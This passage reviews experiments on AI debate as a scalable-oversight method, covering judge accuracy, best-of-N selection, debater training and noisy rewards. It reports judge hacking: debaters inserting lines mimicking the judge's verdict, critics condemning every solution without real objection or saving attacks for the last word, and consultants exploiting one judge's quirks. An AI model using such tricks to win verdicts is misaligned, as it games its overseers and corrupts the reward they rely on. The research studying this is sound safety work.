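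The debaters' earlier training is another possible source. The companies that made these models had trained them to be honest, and the models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reworked their prompts to reduce this and chose tempting wrong answers that a debater could plausibly defend, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they already believed, and presents this as support for the 2018 claim. The finding supports that claim only where the beliefs are correct, because a sincerely mistaken model would have the same advantage when defending its mistake.

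Khan and colleagues checked for judge hacking by replacing the selector, which had been the same model as the judge, with GPT-4-Base. Judge accuracy was lower and rose less steeply with debater skill. This was puzzling because judge hacking should be worst when the selector and the judge are the same model, since the selector then finds exactly what appeals to that judge. Khan and colleagues put the result down to the two models preferring different arguments. GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured whichever answer came in a particular position, so the comparison is a poor test of judge hacking.

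### Why better consultants misled the judge

In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that honesty training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

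That could happen if one side's speeches vary more in score than the other's. If a debater's scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 speeches is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the side with the wider spread gains more from selection. In the debates, the selector's scores did vary much more for the false side, but judge accuracy still rose, so the difference in spread can't be the whole explanation.

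The judge was also unusually gullible. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, it believed the consultant around 90% of the time. For example, a judge that accepted 94% of true cases and 86% of false ones would score 54%, the accuracy Khan and colleagues measured. The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy is therefore partly due to this judge doing especially badly with a single speaker.

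The NYU Alignment Research Group varied debater skill through model choice, fine-tuning and best-of-N, and used a judge fine-tuned to give better-calibrated probabilities. In its preliminary experiments, judge accuracy rose with debater skill, but it also rose in baselines without debate's distinctive features. If this result holds up, rising accuracy on a reading test isn't enough to show that opposition between debaters caused the increase.

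### When the judge can see everything

One objection to Khan and colleagues' result is that it comes from a single narrow domain, a reading test in which the judge can't see the text and has to depend on the debaters. A harder test would use a weaker model as judge, let it see everything the debaters see, and measure whether it does better with debate than when it answers alone.

Khan and colleagues tried versions of this before settling on QuALITY, and report the failures in an appendix. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, it did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than when it answered directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on a broad test of academic knowledge. The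 researchers suspected that the judge was the bottleneck, and thought trained debaters or stronger models might still succeed.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the harder test on a larger scale, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, and in these the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

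Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on every type of task. On tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat the unaided judge, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Every judge did even better when it could read the article. On text tasks with nothing hidden, debate had mixed results against the unaided judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
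| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The middle two rows are the most relevant to supervising a stronger model, and in them debate brought a small benefit or none. The other rows are less relevant because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to gain much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

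Kenton and colleagues (2024) also had Gemini 1.5 Pro write four speeches at each turn and pick the one it judged most persuasive. This seemed to raise its Elo rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy, which they call a mildly negative sign for training. This is a weaker test than Khan and colleagues' experiment because the best of four speeches is only about one standard deviation more persuasive than the mean, and the debater chose its own speeches and may not have known what would persuade the judge.

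They then rated five debaters of different strengths. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the true side. On the tasks with hidden articles, this advantage appeared to grow slightly with skill, and judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were stronger. On the tasks without hidden text, the advantage showed no clear trend with skill, and accuracy changed little. The growing advantage that Khan and colleagues found may therefore occur mainly in tasks where the judge needs the debaters to find evidence.

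### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested the open formats, where a model defends the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was correct 88% of the time on tasks with hidden articles, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on the image task.

In open consultancy, the judge tended to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepted correct answers somewhat less often and rejected wrong ones much more often. On tasks with hidden articles, the judge was more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate, because the model was usually right and the judge usually accepted its answer.

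For training, the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers matters more than overall accuracy. Suppose a hypothetical model is right 88% of the time. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones. In debate, the judge accepts 75% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones.

| Format | Judge accuracy | Gap in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 81% | 5 points |
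| Open debate | 73% | 35 points |

The less accurate judge gives a learning signal seven times as strong. Kenton and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from their real results that open debate is less likely to amplify a model's mistakes. They got these results by selecting the relevant cases from debates with assigned sides. The opponent always had to disagree, even when the first debater was right, which may explain why the judge rejected more correct answers.

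### Selecting the proposer, the critic and the rebuttal

Gould and colleagues measured proposer accuracy directly. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. They could then calculate the effect of selecting samples more or less strictly for any of the three roles.

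The calculation works backwards from the end of the debate. The selected rebuttals determine each critique's score, the selected critiques determine each solution's score, and the proposer picks the solution with the best score. An invented example without rebuttals shows how selecting critiques is supposed to help. The judge gives a wrong program 0.8 if the critique misses its bug and 0.1 if the critique finds it. A correct program gets 0.7 whatever the critic writes. If one critique in ten finds the bug, the wrong program averages 0.73 and wins. With a best-of-10 critic, at least one of ten critiques finds the bug 65% of the time, so the wrong program's average drops to 0.34 and the correct program wins.

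The experiment used 28 questions from three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems, ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids, and miniF2F contains mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that a computer can check. The number of questions was small because the debaters alone cost about $500 per question.

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict, with no critic, raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. On ARC, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. A fixed judge's verdict can therefore be a good or bad reward depending on the task, and a developer couldn't tell which from the win rate alone.

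Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, improved accuracy and counteracted the judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean. A rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while the proposer won more often. To check whether the gains came only from writing more, Gould and colleagues also let the proposer think longer. Debate still helped more than the extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but it helped less on Lean.

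Selecting the strongest critiques, the adversarial part of the game, made no detectable difference on average. One reason may be that ordinary critiques already find bugs often enough. In the invented example, if three critiques in ten found the bug instead of one, the wrong program would average 0.59 against an ordinary critic and lose without any selection. A follow-up analysis of the real data is consistent with this. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

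This null result is weak evidence against training critics. As selection becomes stricter, the estimates depend on fewer samples and become noisier, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The critics also couldn't reason privately before responding, so they had to start listing flaws before finding one. Some withdrew several false alarms before reaching the real error, and by then the judge may have stopped trusting them. Gould and colleagues suggest that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

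Their transcripts show that selection did help on half of the ten programming questions, usually by favouring critiques that worked out a numerical counterexample. One question asks for the expected number of moves before a random walker has visited every point on a star-shaped network, and the proposer's formula was wrong. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, calculated 6, and wrote that the formula matched by accident, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In a strong critique, the critic used the same network but stated that the true value was 4 while the formula gave 6, which brought the score down to 0.

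The true value is 5, since the walker needs one move to reach a neighbour and then four on average to reach the other. The winning critique's conclusion that the formula fails was right, but the number it used as proof was false. Rewarding the critique based on the judge's verdict would have reinforced the bad arithmetic along with the correct conclusion.

### When a critic makes the verdict a better reward

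Elasky and colleagues tested, without selecting arguments, whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts accurate enough to use as rewards. In their format, the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer, and the judge can see the whole problem. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over open consultancy on three pairings, though one of those gains shrank to about 7 points under a simpler prompt. Debate had no effect on the other two pairings. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often, and they did not reject noticeably more correct answers.

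The successful pairings were those in which the critic could classify solutions better than the judge could from the answer alone. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In one failed pairing, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that judges did some checking of their own in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, judges mostly summarised what it had written. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

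In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal published an update, *When does debate help a weak judge*, which added mathematics and reported gains over consultancy on five of eight pairings. The update's macro-F1 scores also allow a comparison with a judge who sees only the answer.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | With proposer's defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
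| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

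In mathematics, all three judges did worse when they saw the proposer's defence than when they saw only the answer. For the gpt-oss pairing, debate did better than consultancy, but the judge only matched its performance with the answer alone. For the weakest pairing, the judge stayed below that level even with debate.

A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 can favour debate even if debate doesn't help the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, a judge who guesses at random and says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one who says it 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 gain on their strongest programming pairing. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong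 answers it accepts. A proposer learns from this same gap. On the five successful pairings, the gap was about 12 to 29 points wider with debate than with consultancy.

The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an elaborate grading aid than an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial. Their judges depended heavily on the critic. For the strongest programming pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better-informed critic's assessments without scrutiny. That works while the critic is trying to be accurate, but a critic trained to win verdicts would have an incentive to exploit the judge's trust.

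### What fixed debaters can hide about training

Tests without training can mislead developers about the value of extra rounds of argument. Khan and colleagues found that more rounds did not make judges more accurate and made weak judges worse. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between one round and three. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. A developer who relied on these results would drop the rebuttals to save money.

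Yet the rebuttal helped when Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weakened judge, and it slowed the decline in the judge's reliability during training. A test with fixed debaters could not have shown this, because its debaters do not keep adapting to the judge. Gould and colleagues' selection experiments fall between these two setups, and the rebuttal improved accuracy on two of their three tasks.

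Bad results under selection are still a useful warning. If choosing among a few samples raises wins and lowers accuracy, as it did on LiveCodeBench without a critic, training on judge verdicts is likely to go further in that direction.

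## Training debaters to win on two-answer reading questions

Two early studies changed the debaters' weights rather than only selecting speeches. Radhakrishnan reported the first in 2023, which used Claude 2 and was done at Anthropic. Arnesen and colleagues published the second in 2024, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026. Both studies used QuALITY questions cut down to two answers and assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the debaters never chose an answer in training and the main test was judge accuracy.

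### Anthropic's 2023 run

Earlier attempts at Anthropic had run into trouble because the models ignored their opponents' arguments and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore gave each side a single speech, written without sight of the other's. Training used 1,586 questions, with another 500 held back for testing, and went as follows:

1. A Claude 2 debater reads the story and writes one argument for each answer.
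2. Software marks each quotation as verified or unverified.
3. The judge, another version of Claude 2, reads the question, the answers and both arguments, but not the story. It produces a raw score, or logit, for each answer.
4. Each argument earns the score of its own answer minus the score of the other, and reinforcement learning adjusts the debater accordingly.
5. On a random share of the questions, the judge also trains, by supervised learning, to name the correct answer after reading the arguments.

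At first, Radhakrishnan added a second reward from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a piece of text. Further runs without it gave similar results, so the verdict reward alone was enough to train the debater.

The debaters became more persuasive, by about 100 Elo points according to *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI about the same project. Best-of-N sampling added to the gains from reinforcement learning. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought the debater was getting better at finding the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

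Judge accuracy also rose. As a control, Radhakrishnan trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and correct answers without showing it any arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge learned nothing that carried over to new questions, so the other judge must have learned something about evaluating arguments, not just which kinds of answer tend to be correct. With 500 test questions, a single accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 4.6-point rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

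### Why the gain cannot be credited to verdict reward

During this run, the debater learned from verdicts while the judge learned from correctness labels, and either could have raised accuracy. The table suggests that the judge's training did. Each accuracy is averaged over the study's whole range of debaters, from untrained to most trained, so the rows differ in how long the judge had trained on correct answers but not in how good the debaters were.

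Radhakrishnan also compared each version of the judge's accuracy across debaters of different strengths. Stronger debaters did not clearly make a fixed judge more accurate, though verdict reward did no visible harm either. The toy model gives this result when training raises $s_T$ and $s_F$ equally and leaves $d$ unchanged. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were too weak for an improvement to appear.

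The better arguments may still have helped indirectly, by giving the judge more useful examples to learn from. Testing this would take two more runs, one training only the judge and the other training only the debaters. Radhakrishnan proposed something close to the second run as a next step, in which both the judge and the debater are trained on tasks with known answers, then the judge is frozen while the debater continues training on a new kind of task.

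In some initial experiments the judge was not trained, and the debater picked up stylistic tricks that worked on this judge. When defending a wrong answer, it would always begin by granting that the correct answer might look right at first glance, then say that a closer look favoured the other one. Training the judge in parallel solved the problem. A judge trained on the correct answers can learn that this opening is a sign of a wrong answer, and the trick then loses debates. The labels therefore protected the verdict reward from judge hacking, even though the debater's own reward never included them.

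The trained judge's accuracy still depended heavily on the two debaters being about equally strong, although less so for the version trained for 50 steps than for earlier versions.

Verifying quotations protected against misleading arguments less than one might expect. One published debate was about where a character named Dan took Blote, who wanted a time machine. The correct answer was a prison. The debater arguing for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, used only verified quotations, including Blote's remark on arrival that this must be the assembly area. The debater arguing for the prison relied on a passage about a barred door, but the software marked that quotation as unverified. The software could reject a quotation over an innocent copying error, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A debater defending the correct answer could therefore lose credit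 for its best evidence while its opponent misled the judge with genuine quotations.

### A judge that stays fixed

Arnesen and colleagues finished tuning their GPT-4-Turbo judge before training the debaters. They tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, and about a tenth of those verdicts were wrong.

The researchers tuned the judge for two reasons. The training reward was the judge's confidence, and the untuned judge was badly overconfident. It was also too agreeable. In consultancy, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained, although the consultant was defending the wrong answer in half the cases. After tuning, the researchers measured the judge's confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name as its next word, which was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote down.

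In preliminary work, the same group at New York University took speeches for wrong answers and added a sentence at the start and end that restated the question along with the wrong answer. This alone raised an untuned judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. Ending a speech with a line that imitated the judge's own output and named the speaker as the winner worked just as well. Tuning the judge on human verdicts removed both effects. Debaters trained against the untuned judge could have learned such tricks and won more often without improving their arguments.

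In preliminary work by Arnesen and colleagues, untuned open models tended to sound like school debaters, greeting the judge with "Good morning" and running out of space before they reached their main points. The group therefore first trained Llama 3 to imitate 2,574 existing debate speeches. People had written 564 of these, and the rest came from the GPT-4-Turbo debaters that Khan and colleagues had strengthened with best-of-32 selection. Arnesen and colleagues then trained the resulting model on judge verdicts.

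### From branching debates to a training signal

Arnesen and colleagues branched each training debate by sampling two versions of every speech from one debater, the target, and one version from its opponent. The target's two openings, each followed by two versions of its second speech, produced four complete debates for the judge to score.

Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that follow the first opening, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the two that follow the second. Each opening's score is the average of its two debates, so the first gets 0.7 and the second gets 0.5. Each second speech gets the score of its own debate. This gives three pairs of speeches to compare, one pair of openings and a pair of second speeches after each opening. Repeating the process with the other debater as the target gives six pairs per question, so Arnesen and colleagues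 obtained 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. They then did this again with the partly trained model, and trained the final debater on both sets together, starting again from the imitation model.

They trained on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a model using pairs of outputs in which one is better. Let $\pi_\theta(s)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a speech $s$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ the probability that the imitation model gives to it. The preference that the model has acquired for speech $s_0$ over $s_1$ is

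$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_0)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_1)}\right),$$

where $\beta$, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may drift from where it started. Standard DPO pushes $P_\theta$ towards 1 for the better speech, however small the difference in quality. Arnesen and colleagues instead used the target given earlier, $P = \sigma(\gamma r_0 - \gamma r_1)$, which depends on how much more the judge was convinced. The loss that training minimises is

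$$L = H(P, P_\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The cross-entropy $H(P, P_\theta) = -P \log P_\theta - (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$ is smallest when $P_\theta$ equals $P$. The term $L_{\text{SFT}}$, which has a small weight of $\alpha = 0.005$, is an ordinary imitation loss that encourages the model to make the better speech more probable.

For the two openings above, the target is 0.80. Ignoring the small imitation term, the loss is lowest when the odds of the first speech over the second are about 16 times what they were at the start of training. If the rewards had been 0.51 and 0.50, the odds would need to grow only 1.15-fold. Standard DPO would treat the two cases identically and keep increasing the odds in both.

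Arnesen and colleagues ran one round of training with each of several rewards and found that using the size of the judge's confidence made a difference. Debaters rewarded with the log-odds of the judge's confidence, which is close to Radhakrishnan's reward, won 71% of their debates against debaters trained with standard DPO. But they won only 42% against debaters rewarded with the confidence itself, so the researchers used that reward from then on.

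### More wins and a slightly more accurate judge

The researchers tested debaters from different stages of training on 433 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset. Based on Elo ratings, the imitation model would win 31% of debates against an average debater in this group, and the fully trained model would win 67%. In debates between the two, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the imitation model (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters received no reward for making it accurate. The result is therefore direct evidence that training debaters on verdicts can make the verdicts more accurate. The Anthropic run could not provide this evidence.

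The improvement in judge accuracy is small next to the gain in persuasiveness. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. A rise in judge accuracy from 75% to 79%, for example, would add only about 40 points to the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. The researchers decided each win by combining two debates with the sides swapped, which makes the stronger debater's lead look larger, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, most of what the debaters learned seems to have helped them equally whether they argued for the correct answer or the wrong one.

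Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing. The judge accepted the imitation model's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's 50% of the time. The judge's accuracy showed no relationship with the consultant's skill. In Khan and colleagues' selection experiments, better consultants had made the judge less accurate, but that judge was less sceptical and accepted nearly everything it was told.

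### Which part of debate helps

In debate, unlike in ordinary (single) consultancy, the judge hears both sides, hears them together, and hears debaters who trained against an opponent and can reply to one. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two formats between single consultancy and debate. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge does | Judge accuracy |
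|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Reads one consultant's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Scores a case for each answer separately, then averages the scores | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads both consultants' cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Reads both debaters' cases, including their replies | 77% |

Averaging helps because the judge only has to find the true case stronger than the false one, even if both are convincing. Suppose one consultant defends the correct answer and the judge gives it 0.7, while another defends the wrong answer and the judge gives that 0.6, leaving 0.4 for the correct one. In single consultancy, the judge is right with the first consultant and wrong with the second. Averaging gives the correct answer $(0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55$, so the judge picks it.

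Hearing a case for each answer therefore accounts for 4 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate, and reading the two cases side by side accounts for 3. The other 2 could come from the debaters' replies or from their having trained against an opponent.

A separate experiment with one speech per side distinguishes between these explanations. With no replies, the judge sees the same format in debate and in double consultancy, and only the speakers' training differs. Debaters were rewarded for convincing a judge that also read the opposing speech, and consultants for convincing a judge that read only theirs. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point onwards, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant.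 The group's preliminary one-speech experiments, with different models, had found no such difference (p = 0.38).

Both kinds of model trained on the same judge's verdicts, but models learned more useful behaviour when the judge was comparing two opposing speeches.

Debate's advantage over double consultancy also depended on the question. Arnesen and colleagues let the imitation model, from which the debaters were trained, choose which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. On those questions, judge accuracy was almost the same with debate (82.5%) and double consultancy (82.2%). On the questions where the model chose wrongly, the judge was still right 65.7% of the time with debate, compared with 62.0% with double consultancy. This is some reassurance against the worry that a model that believes a wrong answer will argue best for it. The reassurance is limited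 because the researchers had trained the imitation model to defend answers, not to pick them, so its choice may be a poor guide to what it would otherwise answer.

### More evidence, but little refutation

The 2018 argument relies on debaters exposing each other's lies. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. The judge was almost as accurate with double consultancy as with debate, although the consultants never saw each other's speeches. In debate, the judge was as accurate after one speech per side as after two. Some transcripts contained what looked like refutations, but these did not seem to affect the verdict. Either the debaters' replies had little substance or the judge made no use of them.

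The most visible change was in the use of evidence. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitation model's. Consultants quoted about 70% less, although this trend was barely significant. They also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent discourages unsupported claims, because they look weak beside supported ones. In the Anthropic run, the amount of quoting stayed roughly constant throughout training, which may be one reason stronger debaters did not make a fixed judge more accurate there.

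Quoting more is a helpful habit on this task because the judge doesn't have the story, and each verified quotation supplies a piece of it. This reason may not apply to other tasks. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* notes that in a long enough debate, the debaters would quote the entire story, and the judge could read it and ignore the arguments.

Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether their models had learned only what appealed to one judge. They showed the same kinds of speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not tuned, and compared win rates under the two judges. Across debaters at different stages of training, the correlation was 0.98, so debaters that won more often with one judge also tended to win more often with the other. For consultants it was only 0.51, which suggests that part of their gain came from exploiting quirks of the judge they had trained against. The debaters'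 result counts against this explanation for their own gains. It does not rule out tricks that work on both judges, which are a real possibility because OpenAI made both models. The comparison also measures persuasion rather than accuracy.

### A judge stronger than the debaters

The GPT-4-Turbo judge lacked the text but was much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges weaker than the models they supervise. The researchers chose this arrangement after informal preliminary tests of weaker judges, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, gave results close to chance. A capable judge is presumably harder to fool, and small debaters are worse at fooling it. Arnesen and colleagues accept that stronger models might still learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments.

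Training was also limited. The debaters produced new debates for only two rounds, and the loss penalised them for drifting from the imitation model. Judge hacking that takes thousands of updates to develop would not have had time to appear.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the study's co-authors, points to a larger gap. The experiments show that a supervisor can become more accurate, but the goal is to train more accurate models. The two-answer format also guarantees that one answer is correct. On an open question, both debaters may be wrong, and the talk says there has been little research on how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training still improves the model.

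When Carro and colleagues reviewed debate training in October 2026, they still cited Arnesen and colleagues' study for the claim that self-play training improves judge accuracy. By then, Kenton and colleagues (2026) had changed most of the set-up. They had a model write its own solutions to mathematics problems and a weaker judge rule on them, and they used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. These changes let them measure whether the model's answers improved.

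## Reinforcement learning with a judge on open-ended mathematics

Two studies published in the summer of 2026 trained debaters in the proposer-and-critic format on competition mathematics, with a weaker model judging whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The debaters learned only from the judge's verdicts, and the researchers used the known answers to measure whether the solutions improved.

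Both studies compare debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the judge-only method, the judge grades the solution without a critic. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer checker replaces the judge. If debate does no better than the judge-only method, the critic has not improved training. If debate does as well as RLVR, training on the judge's verdicts works as well as training on correctness labels.

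RLVR is a useful yardstick but not an exact upper limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, for example because the model wrote 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2. A checker that compares only final answers also gives full reward for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

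### More correct answers and worse verdicts

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (July 2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, as proposer and critic. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They debated problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. In the shorter of two debate formats, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then rebutted the critique and the critic responded again, so the critic had the last word in both formats.

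At each training step, the models debated 64 problems eight times each. The algorithm compared each proposer's reward only with those of the other proposers on the same problem, and did the same for critics. A run of 100 steps cost about $250.

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats produced higher final accuracy than consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's output, but lower accuracy than RLVR. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the differences between the runs disappeared. That judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so adding a critic could help little.

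Meanwhile, the Llama judge became less accurate. In the longer format, its accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language without raising any real objection. In the longer debates, critics also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly.

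Wells and colleagues present these results as an illustration and make no firm claim about which method is better. The curves come from a single random seed, although other runs looked similar. They had also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which could explain some of debate's lead. They had not yet run a control in which the critic was not trained, so it is unclear whether training the critic helped.

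A rise in a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts taught it anything. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which an earlier model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 percentage points on a set of MATH problems when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Llama models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped the Qwen model, and one explanation is that it had already seen the test problems. The gap between debate and consultancy is better evidence, because both used the same model and problems, but it comes from one seed.

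### How a judge that is usually wrong can still teach

A proposer can learn from a bad judge as long as correct solutions earn more reward on average than wrong ones. This would explain why Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving while the judge rejected many of its correct solutions.

Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and 80% of the proposer's solutions are correct. The judge's accuracy is

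$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42,$$

so it is wrong more often than a coin toss. If an accepted solution earns 1 and a rejected one 0, a correct solution earns 0.30 on average, a wrong one earns 0.10, and the average over all solutions is 0.26. Subtracting that average, as many training algorithms do, leaves +0.04 for a correct solution and −0.16 for a wrong one. A perfect judge would give +0.20 and −0.80. The faulty judge therefore pushes the model in the right direction with a fifth of the force.

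Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. They write $J$ for the acceptance rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, which is 0.20 in the example. In a simplified model of group-based training, the share $p$ of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks and corrupted the rewards by varying amounts, and accuracy switched from rising to falling where $J$ crossed zero.

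The equation implies that noise only slows learning, but training stops at some point, and Gupta and Joshi report that noise then also lowers the final accuracy. The type of error matters too. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. The Llama judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, which is the milder kind of error. Elasky and colleagues similarly note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that bad reasoning is fine, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

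Judge accuracy can also fall when the judge has not changed at all. With the same acceptance rates of 30% and 10%, it depends on how good the proposer is:

| Proposer accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 95% | 33% |

A judge that rejects most solutions will make more errors as the proposer improves, because more of the solutions it rejects will be correct. This can't fully explain Wells and colleagues' result, because the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected also rose, and that share doesn't depend on how many solutions are correct.

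The judge can get only so bad before training suffers. If critics became so effective that the judge accepted only 3% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, $J$ would fall to 0.02. If 80% of solutions were correct on average, the judge would reject all eight solutions in a group about 81% of the time. All eight would then earn the same reward, and the algorithm would learn nothing from that problem.

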